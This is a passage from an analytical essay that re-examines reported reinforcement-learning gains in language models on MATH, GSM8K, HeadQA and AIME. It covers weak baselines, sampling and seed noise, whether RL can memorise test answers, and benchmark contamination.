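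The MATH gain is open to similar doubt. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured the same Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at 77.1% on MATH-500. Chen and colleagues report 68.80% before RL and 74.04% after. If their test split is MATH-500, as seems likely, the model scored higher before RL in Hochlehnert and colleagues' evaluation than after RL in Chen and colleagues'. Hochlehnert and colleagues tuned the sampling settings for each model, used its own chat template and allowed answers of up to 32,768 tokens. The RL-trained model might also score higher under those conditions, so the comparison does not prove that the five-point gain is an illusion, but how much of it would remain is unknown.

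The starting scores are also less well supported than the trained models' scores. Chen and colleagues averaged ten runs for each trained model, but their starting scores are unchanged from the earlier version of the paper and have no confidence intervals. Both MATH starting scores are multiples of 0.2 points, as a single run on 500 problems would produce.

Low starting scores are common in this literature, and they account for the discrepancies that Chandak and colleagues found in most of the seven widely shared RL papers they examined. In several cases, the RL-trained model did worse than the starting model did when properly evaluated. Chandak and colleagues list possible causes of the low starting scores: the wrong prompt format, a parser that misses correct answers, unsuitable sampling temperatures, a tight limit on answer length, and the absence of worked examples in the prompt. RL can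 overcome most of these problems by teaching the model to suit the evaluation, which raises the score without any change in reasoning.

The first paper on their list, *Spurious Rewards*, reported that RL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 28.8 points with correct rewards and 21.4 with random rewards. It gave the model's starting score as about 49%, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%. From that higher baseline, the gains would be roughly 14 and 6 points.

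This subtraction has the same flaw as the MATH comparison above. Chandak and colleagues did not rerun the models, so a better evaluation might also have raised the scores after RL. Even so, accuracy is not evidence of new reasoning ability if better prompting and sampling settings alone can produce it.

Another fault is giving the two models different numbers of attempts. According to Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, papers often report pass@k with a large *k* for the RL-trained model but allow the starting model far fewer samples, so part of the gain comes from extra attempts. When they reran published models with matched budgets, answer checkers and dataset versions, they found that the published AIME 2024 scores were higher than in the reruns, by 7.87 points for STILL-3 and 6.14 for Polaris-7B. Some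 of the original papers had averaged their samples differently, so Tu and colleagues treat these differences as a sign of how sensitive the scores are to the evaluation method, and don't accuse anyone of inflating them.

### Three sources of error

Even with a sound starting score, a gain of a few points could be due to chance. Scores vary with the answers the model samples and the problems the benchmark's makers choose. They also vary with random choices in training, such as the order of the problems and the attempts the model samples.

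Chen and colleagues' published intervals cover only the variation from sampling answers, because the ten evaluation runs behind each score use the same trained model and the same problems. They would be just as narrow if the test split happened to contain unusually easy problems or the training run was a lucky one.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example of error that repeated runs miss. On 100 true-or-false questions, one model gets 50 right and another gets 52. Each model gives the same answers on every run, so rerunning the test never changes the scores. But if the first model would get half the questions in the wider pool right, its score on a fresh random set of 100 would have a standard deviation of 5 questions. A lead of two questions is therefore no evidence that the second model is better in general.

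For a model that scores *p* on *N* problems with one answer per problem, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the score, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*). With 74% on 500 problems, it is

√(0.74 × 0.26 / 500) ≈ 0.0196,

or about 2 points. A 95% interval extends about twice as far in each direction, from roughly 70% to 78%.

This figure combines the error from sampled answers with the error from the choice of problems. The size of each part depends on how the model's success rate varies between problems. Wang finds that a Beta(*p*, 1 − *p*) distribution, which describes a model that solves most problems either nearly always or nearly never, fits real benchmarks well. The two parts are then equal, at about 1.4 points each for the MATH example. Averaging ten runs cuts the error from sampled answers to 0.44 points but leaves the error from the choice of problems at 1.4.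 The 95% interval is ±0.9 points if it covers only the sampled answers, which is in line with the published intervals, and ±2.9 points if it also covers the choice of problems.

The test-split sizes for DeepScaler and HeadQA are missing, but they are probably 740 and 490 problems. In the earlier version by Chen and colleagues, eleven of the twelve single-run scores on DeepScaler correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 740, and ten of the twelve on HeadQA to a whole number out of 490. With these sizes and one answer per problem, the standard error would be about 1.8 points on DeepScaler and 2.0 on HeadQA, compared with 0.8 on GSM8K.

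Very small test sets can produce the wrong ranking of models. Verma describes an evaluation in which the ranking changed when the test set grew from 36 samples to 500.

### Comparing models on the same problems

The standard error of a single score exaggerates the uncertainty in a comparison, because both models face the same problems. If the test split is unusually easy, both scores rise and the difference barely changes. A paired comparison takes advantage of this by computing the difference on each problem first and then its average. In symbols,

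Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B),

where A and B are the two models' results on a problem and the covariance, Cov, is large when they succeed and fail on the same ones.

The 7B model's score on MATH rose from 68.8% to about 74%, or from 344 to 370 problems out of 500. Treating the scores as if they came from separate tests gives a standard error of 2.9 points for the difference. The gain of 5.2 points is then 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. If the problem-by-problem results showed 50 problems going from wrong to right and 24 going from right to wrong, the other 426 would contribute almost nothing to the error. The paired standard error would be √(74 − 26²/500)/500, or 1.7 points, and the same gain would be about three standard errors from zero.

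For two typical models that score about 50% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem can detect a difference of 11 points or more. Comparing the models problem by problem and averaging over many answers lowers this threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

Chen and colleagues publish only average scores, so readers can't make the paired calculation for their models. That calculation would be especially useful for comparing the train-split and test-split models, which have the same starting point and probably agree on most problems. But a paired interval would account only for how the choice of test problems affects the scoring. The test-split model was also trained on those problems, so a different set would have produced a different model.

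### Repeating the training

To measure the error from training, someone has to train the model again with another seed, the number that fixes the computer's random choices. Several 2026 papers did so for GRPO and similar methods:

- In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), GRPO's average over six mathematics benchmarks had a standard deviation of about 0.45 points across three seeds, at both 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.
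- In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which covers RL on programming problems, the standard deviation was under 0.5 points for 32B models and about 0.7 to 1.0 for 7B models.
- In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), fine-tuning runs that differed only in their seed varied about twice as much as the error bar that people usually quote would suggest.

If the standard deviation of one run is 0.5 to 1 point, the standard deviation of the difference between two independent runs is 0.7 to 1.4 points. Every gap between the train-split and test-split models in the table above is under one point, so retraining could plausibly reverse any of them. The gains on HeadQA are far too large for this variation to matter, but it could matter for the 3B model's gains of 1.6 to 2.4 points on DeepScaler and MATH.

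The number of runs needed rises steeply as the difference shrinks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% threshold, an experimenter needs about 15.7 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)² runs per condition. With a standard deviation of 0.5 points, five runs per condition would be enough to detect the 3B model's gap of 0.94 points on GSM8K, but the 7B model's gap of 0.15 points would take about 175. No one is likely to run that many, so it is sensible to treat the 7B model's gap as too small to measure.

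Using the same seeds for both methods can help, as using the same problems does. In *The Illusion of Diversity*, VEPO, a variant of GRPO, beat GRPO by 2.3, 2.4 and 1.9 points in three matched pairs of 7B runs. The results in *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) were less consistent. On AIME problems, GRPO led another variant at pass@1 by 0.1 and 0.5 points with two seeds, but trailed it by 1.0 with the third, which the main experiment used. At pass@256, the variant led with all three seeds.

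Picking the best run can greatly exaggerate the gain. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, trained one model 16 times with random rewards on a fixed set of answers. Accuracy began at 13.5% and rose by an average of 4.5 points, but the best run ended at 80.0%. Results vary much less with ordinary RLVR than with random rewards, but a single striking run still needs repeating.

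Choosing the checkpoint with the highest score creates a milder version of the same problem. If five checkpoints are equally good and each score has an error of 1.4 points, the highest score will be about 1.6 points too high on average. *DyJR* (2026) acknowledges this risk in its own comparison, which had no separate validation set, but avoided it because the last checkpoint had the best average in every run. Another remedy is to score the chosen checkpoint again on fresh problems.

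### How the scores changed between versions

The two versions of the paper by Chen and colleagues show how unstable such numbers can be. The 7B model's OPG on DeepScaler rose from −5.07% to 0.66% because the train-split score fell from 44.73% to 42.36%, while the test-split score hardly changed. The share of gain recovered fell from 131% to 96%. A shift of this size is unsurprising because the second version used ten runs instead of one, and sampling answers alone gives a single run on 740 problems an error of about 1.3 points.

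Averaging is a less convincing explanation for some of the MATH scores. The scores of the four models trained on a tenth or a fifth of MATH's train split all rose by 2.8 to 3.2 points between the versions. The error from sampling answers in a single run is about 1.5 points on MATH, so chance could explain one such rise but probably not all four. Perhaps Chen and colleagues retrained these models or chose other checkpoints.

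The change weakens the argument that memorised near copies don't explain the gain, because that argument rests on the 7B model's high score after training on a tenth of MATH's train split. In the earlier version, training on that tenth raised the 7B model's score by only 2.0 points, compared with 6.0 for the full split, and left the 3B model below its starting score. The paper doesn't explain why these scores changed.

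### RL gains measured again

Hochlehnert and colleagues studied these problems on a larger scale. They first ran nine models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters 20 times each on AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and MATH-500. Changing only the random seed used to sample answers, with no retraining, shifted pass@1 by up to 15 points on AIME 2024 and 13 on AMC 2023. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems and AMC 2023 has 40, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 and 2.5 points respectively.

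Evaluation settings mattered about as much. Changing the temperature moved scores by up to 15 points, and changing top-p moved them by up to 8. Running the same model on different computer clusters moved AIME 2024 scores by up to 8 points, even after averaging over several seeds. One model scored 22.2% with one evaluation package and 17.7% with another. Short limits on answer length lowered accuracy, as did leaving out the chat template for instruction-tuned models. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on small benchmarks, with settings tuned for each model.

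They then re-evaluated published models using the same procedure for all of them, averaging ten runs on the AIME and AMC contests and three on the larger benchmarks. Some of the results are below.

| Starting model | RL-trained model | MATH-500 before | MATH-500 after | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | Open-RS1 | 84.9 | 85.1 | 28.7 | 28.9 |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | STILL-3 | 84.9 | 86.6 | 28.7 | 34.7 |
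| R1-Distill 1.5B | DeepScaleR | 84.9 | 87.8 | 28.7 | 37.0 |
| R1-Distill 7B | Light-R1 | 94.1 | 93.5 | 52.3 | 53.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Oat-Zero | 64.3 | 79.4 | 20.7 | 28.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SimpleRL-Zoo | 64.6 | 77.9 | 3.3 | 14.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Open Reasoner Zero | 64.6 | 83.9 | 3.3 | 19.7 |

The size of the gain depends heavily on the starting model. The R1-Distill models had already learned from the worked solutions of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, and most RL runs added little to them. Hochlehnert and colleagues regard only DeepScaleR's improvement as robust across benchmarks. The Qwen models in the last three rows had not been instruction-tuned, and RL raised their MATH-500 scores by 13 to 19 points. But Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B scores 77.1%, so SimpleRL-Zoo's large gain only brings it about level with an existing model. Chen and colleagues began with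 instruction-tuned models, which may explain their modest gains on MATH.

Hochlehnert and colleagues perhaps judge the smaller gains too harshly. They note that the improvements on AIME 2024 fall within the spread of the starting model's scores, but that spread is for single runs, and an average of ten runs is about three times as precise. STILL-3's gain of 6.0 points has a standard error of 2.3 from the sampling of answers, so it is probably real on those 30 problems. It may not extend to other problems, since Hochlehnert and colleagues also report that gains on AIME 2024 often did not appear on the 2025 contest.

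Later work has moved the estimates in both directions. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) uses RL to adapt the starting model to the test task before comparing it with versions trained with RLVR or SFT. The differences between them shrank substantially, which suggests that familiarity with the type of task accounts for much of the usual gain. But because the adaptation is itself RL, it may also give the starting model some of the benefit that the comparison is meant to measure. In *Reachability Is Not Realization* (2026), the starting and trained models answered the same questions with matched answer formats, temperatures and budgets. The trained models still did better in most of these comparisons, so faulty baselines can't explain every gain.

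## Checking whether reinforcement learning could memorise the test answers

OPG and the share of gain recovered both measure the train-split model against the test-split model. The test-split model's score is an upper bound on what memorisation can achieve only if a short run of RL can store answers in the model. If it can't, the test-split model has only practised on different problems, and a train-split model with the same score has not matched what memorisation could achieve. Whether RL can store the answers depends on how much information the rewards carry and which answers the model samples.

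### How much information the rewards carry

In Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), John Schulman estimates how much a model can learn from an RL run. He wanted to work out how few parameters would be enough for low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which uses fewer resources than full training because it freezes the model and trains a small set of added parameters. The number needed depends on how much information those parameters have to hold.

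After each episode, which is one sampled answer together with its reward, the algorithm changes the parameters by

update = direction × advantage.

The direction, which makes the sampled answer more probable, depends only on what the model wrote. Only the advantage depends on the answer key, so the update can't contain more information about the key than the advantage does:

I(update; answer key | history) ≤ H(advantage).

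Here I is the information that two quantities share, H is the average information in a quantity, and the history is everything in training so far. A right-or-wrong reward therefore provides at most about one bit of information per episode, regardless of the answer's length.

Schulman trained on about 10,000 MATH problems with 32 samples for each, so the rewards supplied at most 320,000 bits. The smallest LoRA for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters. He expected this to be more than enough capacity, and the LoRA did match full training on both MATH and GSM8K. SFT supplies much more information per example. A model's prediction loss on text is typically about one bit per token, so 500 worked solutions of 200 tokens each would contain around 100,000 bits.

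The same count works for the test-split model on MATH. If the test split has 500 problems, five samples per problem in each of five epochs give 12,500 episodes and at most 12,500 bits, or 25 per problem. Specifying a whole number below 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so 500 such answers take about 5,000. The rewards could in principle carry every answer twice over, so the bit count alone doesn't rule out memorisation.

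Nor does it show that the model memorised anything. As the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* warns, such arguments give the most that a model could learn, which may be more than it does learn. A reward carries a full bit only when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate *p* it carries

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

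bits on average, which is 0.83 bits at 74%, 0.14 at 2%, and nothing at 0% or 100%. On a problem that the model solves 2% of the time, 25 rewards carry about 3.5 bits. Singling out an answer that the model gives one time in 50 takes 5.6.

### Answers that the model never samples

Sampling limits memorisation more tightly than the bit count does, because the model can't be rewarded for an answer it never samples. If it gives the right answer with probability *p*, the chance of at least one right answer in *n* samples is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With five samples in each of five epochs, *n* is 25.

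| Success rate on the problem | Chance of a success in 25 samples | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 99.9% | 11 |
| 10% | 93% | 29 |
| 2% | 40% | 149 |
| 0.1% | 2.5% | 2,995 |

This assumes that the success rate stays fixed. In practice, training on the other problems may raise it, which would improve the chances. But the model can't find the right answer by elimination, because a group of five wrong answers produces no update.

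On the hardest MATH problems, where a memorised answer would help most, five epochs of RL often give the model no correct answer to memorise. HeadQA questions, by contrast, have four options, so even a model that guesses blindly will hit the right answer to almost every question at least once in 25 attempts. Yet the 7B test-split model reached only 75.6% on the HeadQA questions it had trained on. A failure to sample the right answer can't explain this score unless the model was confidently wrong and kept choosing the same option. More likely, a few rewards at a very small learning rate don't change the model enough.

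### Planted secrets

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, tested the sampling limit directly. They trained the same small LoRA on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with SFT and with GRPO, making three passes over 2,000 prompts. Most of the prompts contained a made-up personnel record and asked for one field of it, so the answer was in the prompt. They also planted secrets, such as "What is the code of user80400?", with the answer 49. These prompts contain no clue to the answer, so a model can give it only if it memorised the code during training.

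A random two-digit code contains 6.6 bits. Tan and colleagues calculated how many of those bits each model had stored from the probability it gave the correct code. SFT stored 92% of the bits in the two-digit codes and 60% of the bits in a set of eight-digit codes, while GRPO stored none of either.

The most frequent secrets appeared 64 times in the training set. GRPO made three passes over the set and sampled eight answers per appearance, for a total of 1,536 answers to each of these questions. By the bit count, the rewards for these answers could carry a two-digit code more than 200 times over. But the untrained model gave the correct code a probability of about 1 in 550, and between 0 and 10 of the 1,536 answers matched it, depending on the secret. Even for the secret with ten matches, the probability of the correct code rose by a factor of only about 1.4. The model never produced any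 of the eight-digit secrets.

GRPO did store some information about the training answers when the model could already produce them. On three-digit addition, where the starting model got 77% right, SFT and GRPO both reached about 94%. Tan and colleagues measured how much better each model predicted the answers to its own training problems than the answers to new ones, and subtracted the same difference for models trained on other additions. That left about 193 bits for SFT and 57 for GRPO, in total across 2,000 problems. A reward for a correct answer reinforces the whole answer, so the limit of one bit per episode does little to prevent the model from memorising answers it samples often.

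SFT used a learning rate ten times higher, which may partly explain the threefold difference. Tan and colleagues also note that longer training, or tasks where the model often samples the relevant content, could lead GRPO to store more. Mathematics benchmarks include many such tasks. If a model solves a problem 40% of the time, RL has many correct answers to reinforce, and memorising the answer would raise the model's pass@1 on that problem by 60 points. So the secrets experiment shows that RL can't memorise what the model never samples, but RL could still memorise answers to a large part of a test like MATH.

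### Thirteen parameters

Another way to test for memorisation is to train too few parameters to store the test answers. Morris and colleagues reduced LoRA to as few as one trainable parameter. Their method adds a weighted mix of fixed random matrices to each adapted layer and trains only the mixing weights, which all the layers can share. With 13 parameters of 16 bits each, the result of training fits into 26 bytes, or 208 bits.

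Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained this way with GRPO on GSM8K's train split, scored about 91% on the held-out problems. If an answer takes 10 bits, a 208-bit update can hold about 20 answers, while GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems. Any gain therefore can't have come from storing answers during RL.

The size of the gain is less clear because Morris and colleagues give two starting scores. In the text, they report that the untrained model scored 76% and gained 15 points. In their results table, it rises from 88.2% to 91.8% with 13 parameters, a gain of 3.6 points, and 76.0% is the starting score of the 3B model. The two starting scores needn't match, because the table covers models trained on a different set of problems and takes its starting scores from another paper. But Chen and colleagues measured the same starting model at 88.40%, which supports the higher score. The 76% could be a slip,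 or a real measurement made with a prompt or answer checker that the model handled badly. If the measurement was real, most of the 15 points would come from adapting to the evaluation, a change that might be small enough to fit into 26 bytes.

The choice of baseline also affects the comparison with SFT. With 13 parameters, SFT reached 83%, which is a modest improvement on 76% but would be a loss of about five points from 88.2%.

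The gains on harder problems depend less on this. In the table, training 13 parameters raises the 7B model's MATH-500 score from 64.6% to 74.6%, and training all 7.6 billion raises it to 78.2%. About three quarters of the gain therefore remains when the update is far too small to hold the answers. Llama models needed more trained parameters. They barely improved with fewer than five and reached 85% on GSM8K with about 500.

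Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that training changed only its style, for instance by making its answers longer. A blog post, *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), offers a compatible explanation, which its author calls speculative. A few bits of RL reward can produce a large gain because every bit concerns success, provided the model can already almost do the task.

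These results don't exclude memorisation that happened before RL. If the starting model had memorised benchmark answers, a tiny RL update might be enough to make it use them.

### Models trained on one difficulty level

The evidence so far suggests that short RL runs memorise little. The strongest evidence against this comes from Chen and colleagues themselves. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sort MATH problems into five difficulty levels, then used RL to train a separate model on each level. They scored every model on training problems from all five levels, including those it had trained on. In a second experiment, they trained models in the same way and scored them on an unseen test set with equal numbers of problems from each level.

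The table compares each model with the untrained one at the level on which it trained. All scores are percentages.

| Model | Level | Trained problems, before | Trained problems, after | Unseen problems, before | Unseen problems, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 1 | 95.5 | 97.0 | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| 7B | 2 | 87.5 | 91.5 | 87.5 | 90.0 |
| 7B | 3 | 76.5 | 83.5 | 82.5 | 85.0 |
| 7B | 4 | 74.0 | 80.0 | 77.5 | 80.0 |
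| 7B | 5 | 52.0 | 64.0 | 50.0 | 52.5 |
| 3B | 1 | 92.0 | 94.5 | 92.5 | 97.5 |
| 3B | 2 | 83.5 | 87.5 | 87.5 | 87.5 |
| 3B | 3 | 69.5 | 75.0 | 77.5 | 80.0 |
| 3B | 4 | 62.5 | 68.0 | 65.0 | 75.0 |
| 3B | 5 | 43.5 | 46.5 | 22.5 | 47.5 |

At level 5, the 7B model gained 12 points on the problems it had trained on but 2.5 on unseen ones, which looks like memorisation. This also fits the sampling limit, because a model that starts at 52% produces plenty of correct answers for RL to reinforce. Across the five levels, the 7B models gained an average of 6.1 points on trained problems and 2.0 on unseen ones.

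The 3B model, by contrast, gained 3 points on trained level 5 problems and 25 on unseen ones, which memorisation would not predict. The untrained 3B model's score of 22.5% on the unseen problems is odd, because it scored 43.5% on the level 5 training problems and had not trained on either set. Over the other four levels, the 3B model's average gain was 4.4 points on both trained and unseen problems.

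These tests are small, probably with 40 unseen problems per level, because every score on those problems is a multiple of 2.5 points. At that size, the 7B model's level 5 gain of 2.5 points is one problem, and a score near 50% has a standard error of about 8 points. The training-problem scores are multiples of 0.5 points, which suggests 200 problems per level and a standard error of about 3.5 points. The 12-point gain on the training problems is therefore probably real, but the true gain on unseen problems could easily be as large.

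Checkpoint selection also makes the results harder to compare. For the unseen problems, Chen and colleagues kept the checkpoint that scored highest on those same problems, which tends to inflate the scores. They imply that they chose the checkpoints for the other experiment differently, but don't say how. If they kept the checkpoint that did best on the level it trained on, that would inflate the scores on trained problems too.

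Of these models, the one trained on a given difficulty level beats the average of the other four on that level. For the 7B models, the lead grows from under 3 points on the two easiest levels to 9 points on the hardest. Chen and colleagues interpret this as the Oracle gap, which averaging over difficulty levels had hidden. But unlike the others, the leading model has both practised at that difficulty and seen those very problems. On unseen problems, where only the practice can help, the 7B models' average lead shrinks from 4.5 points to 1.6. With 40 problems per level, this is only suggestive evidence that the larger model fitted individual problems to some extent.

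Other work finds that RL can store particular answers. In Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), Kevin Lu writes that repeated RL epochs on the same prompt often lead to "simple memorization of the final answer", especially in large models. He gives no measurements, and notes that other researchers have had success with a single training problem. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) reports that a model remembers a false statement it made up when RL reinforces it, and that later checkpoints recall the statement about as well as earlier ones. Adding a KL penalty reduced the memorisation score by only 0.52 points on average, so the drift penalty Chen and colleagues used probably wouldn't prevent memorisation by itself. The finding is consistent with the sampling limit, because the model had written the statements itself.

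### Does training on hard problems transfer to easy ones?

Chen and colleagues also claim that training on hard problems carries over to easy ones, but not the reverse. Their main example is that the 7B model scores 94.5% on level 1 when trained on level 5, but 52.0% on level 5 when trained on level 1.

The untrained model scores 95.5% on level 1, the easiest problems, and 52.0% on level 5, the hardest. Training on level 5 lowered its level 1 score by a point, while training on level 1 did not change its level 5 score.

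On levels 1 to 4, the model trained on level 5 differs from the untrained model by −1.0, +3.5, +1.5 and −1.0 points. Averaged over all ten pairs of levels in each direction, the 7B models improved by 0.9 points on levels easier than the one they trained on and 2.4 points on harder ones, the opposite of the claim. The 3B models improved by 1.9 points on easier levels and 0.9 on harder ones. Easy levels leave less room for improvement, and none of these differences is large enough to show whether training helps more on easier or harder levels.

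Chen and colleagues make the same mistake when interpreting the 3B model's results on unseen problems. After training on level 1, the easiest level, the model's score on level 5, the hardest, rose from 22.5% to 32.5%. They describe the trained model as dropping to "just 32.50%" on level 5, and take this as evidence of shallow heuristics that break down on harder problems.

The results better support a weaker claim, that training on hard problems produces a larger overall gain than training on easy ones. On the balanced test set, the untrained 3B model scored 69.0%, the 3B models trained on levels 1 and 2 averaged 72.0%, and those trained on levels 4 and 5 averaged 78.5%. For the 7B models, the advantage of training on hard problems is only 2 to 2.5 points, or four to five problems out of 200. About half of the 3B models' improvement comes from level 5 problems, where the untrained model's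 score looks too low.

### Building a valid ceiling

A model trained on the test split can serve as an upper bound on memorisation only if it has trained long enough to memorise the answers. Researchers should train it until its accuracy on the test problems stops rising, then report that accuracy and the number of epochs it took.

Five epochs are unlikely to be enough for a model to memorise the answers. With 16 problems per batch, five epochs on 500 problems make about 156 updates, whereas five epochs on MATH's official train split of 7,500 make over 2,300. In *RLoop*, accuracy on new problems levelled off after about 140 steps, but the training reward was still rising after more than 700. A run stopped when validation accuracy levels off will therefore end long before the model has finished fitting its training problems. In the 20-epoch run by Chen, Zheng and colleagues, the model's accuracy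 on its training problems was still only 77% after 160 attempts at each.

The ceiling is the highest score that training on the test problems can produce, so it is right to choose the checkpoint that scores best on them, though doing this for an ordinary model would be cheating. The experimenter should also try a higher learning rate and a weaker drift penalty, since settings chosen for stable learning may prevent memorisation.

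More epochs won't help RL memorise answers to problems that the model never solves. The report should include the share of problems that produced at least one correct sample during training, which is easy to log. If only 85% of the problems ever earned a reward, a final score of 84% means that RL has memorised nearly every answer it could, and the remaining problems provide no evidence about memorisation. Drawing more samples on the hard problems would raise the share that earn a reward.

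A control with false answers could show whether the model can memorise answers at all in this setup. On a multiple-choice test like HeadQA, the experimenter could replace the correct answer to 100 questions with a randomly chosen wrong option. These should be questions on which the model's answers vary, so that it sometimes samples the false one. Medical knowledge would not lead the model to the false answers, so if it learns to give them, it has memorised them. If it doesn't, its score on the ordinary questions is not a ceiling. The opposite control would train on the test split with the 13-parameter method, which would let the model practise on the test problems but not store their answers.

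The short run is still needed alongside the long one. Training the test-split model for the same number of updates as the train-split model shows whether practising on the test problems is better than practising on others. Training it fully shows how much a model could gain by memorising the test problems. The two runs can give very different values of OPG. The 7B model's published test-split score on MATH is 74.00%, which gives an OPG of −0.05%. If longer training raised that score to 98%, OPG would be 24%, with the same benchmark and train-split model.

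## Checking for leaked and overlapping problems

A model memorises few answers during a short RL run, but it may have learned benchmark answers before RL began. People post benchmark problems and solutions on web pages and in code repositories, which developers collect as training text. The train split may also contain near copies of test problems.

### Finishing a problem from its opening words

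Alibaba has not released Qwen2.5's training data, so outsiders have to look for contamination in the model's output. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) cut each problem off partway and let the model continue the text, always taking the most probable next token. They counted how often the continuation matched the rest of the problem exactly. One MATH-500 problem begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B continued with the original question, whether 2²⁴ is a perfect *n*th power, and correctly answered 7. Llama-3.1-8B made up a different question about divisors.

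The table shows the percentage of problems for which each model reproduced the last 40% of the text word for word when given the first 60%.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Minerva | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

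AIME 2025 and this version of LiveMathBench appeared after Qwen2.5's release in September 2024. The two AIME contests make the best comparison because they have the same style and differ mainly in date. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 6 of the 30 problems from 2024 and none from 2025.

Wu and colleagues also found that the continuation contained the right answer for 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 2.4% with Llama-3.1-8B. This contrast is misleading, because Llama-3.1-8B solved only 1.6% of the complete problems under the same settings. The instruction-tuned Llama is a fairer comparison. The appendix also covers Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the larger of the two main models that Chen and colleagues trained. The last column below divides accuracy on the truncated problems by accuracy on the complete ones.

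| Model | Chat template | Complete problem | First 60% only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | no | 72.2 | 53.6 | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | no | 72.8 | 31.2 | 43% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | no | 43.6 | 15.0 | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | yes | 72.2 | 20.8 | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | yes | 38.8 | 10.6 | 27% |

Even Llama keeps about a third of its accuracy, so some fragments probably contain enough to work out or guess the answer. With the chat template, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct keeps a barely larger share than Llama. The evidence that the model memorised answers is therefore much stronger for Qwen2.5-Math-7B than for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which produced most of the OPG results.

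That doesn't rule out memorisation in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A chat template prompts the model to reply to a message rather than continue a text, so it may hide memorised problems that the model would still recall when given their full wording. Further training may hide them too. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen3-8B-Base, a newer model from Alibaba, completed 32.0% of the problems, but the version with further training completed only 5.8%.

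Wu and colleagues did not test GSM8K or HeadQA. *Llemma* (2023) offers some reassurance about GSM8K. It reports a search of an open collection of mathematical web pages and code for runs of 30 consecutive words from MATH and GSM8K. The search found matches for about 7% of MATH's test problems, but for only two of GSM8K's. In a sample of 100 matches for MATH, half the pages also gave the correct answer. Qwen2.5's training data may differ from this collection, but GSM8K seems to have leaked much less than MATH.

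### Arithmetic problems that nobody has seen

A model can't have memorised problems that did not exist when it was trained. Wu and colleagues therefore wrote a program that generates random arithmetic. The resulting dataset, RandomCalculation, combines whole numbers from 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, using the four basic operations. It has 1,000 problems for each length from 1 to 20 steps. One five-step problem is

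45² − (94/6) ÷ ((76/4) ÷ (19/5) − 35³) + 81² ≈ 8586.000365.

A model rarely gets every decimal right, so a right-or-wrong reward would almost always be 0. Wu and colleagues gave partial credit instead. If the model answers *a* and the correct answer is *b*, the reward is

*r* = 1 − 0.5 × min(|*a* − *b*|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|*a* − *b*| / |*b*|, 1),

leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In the example, 8586 earns more than 0.999, 8587 earns about 0.5, and 0 earns nothing.

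They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO twice, once on 5-step problems and once on 10-step problems, each time using 700 problems for training and 300 for validation. With accurate rewards, the model's score rose steadily and passed the starting model's best-of-16 score. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct behaved similarly, except that accurate rewards didn't raise its score above its own starting best-of-16 score.

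So RL can improve a Qwen model on problems it could not have memorised. Wu and colleagues also argue that contamination explains why random rewards help the same model on MATH-500. Their RandomCalculation experiment is weaker evidence for this, because the dataset differs from MATH-500 in other ways besides being new. It uses graded rewards and mostly tests careful calculation, whereas competition problems also require finding a method.

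### A proposed mechanism for recall

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how RL might bring out answers that a model has memorised but doesn't reliably give. They examined Qwen2.5-Math-7B after RL with spurious rewards, which are random or otherwise unrelated to sound reasoning.

Yan and colleagues first measured perplexity, which is low when a text is predictable to a model. As RL with incorrect rewards continued, the answers to MATH-500 problems became more predictable to Qwen, while the full text of problem and answer became less predictable. For Llama, both became less predictable. They take the divergence in Qwen as a sign that RL had opened a shortcut from the problem to a stored answer.

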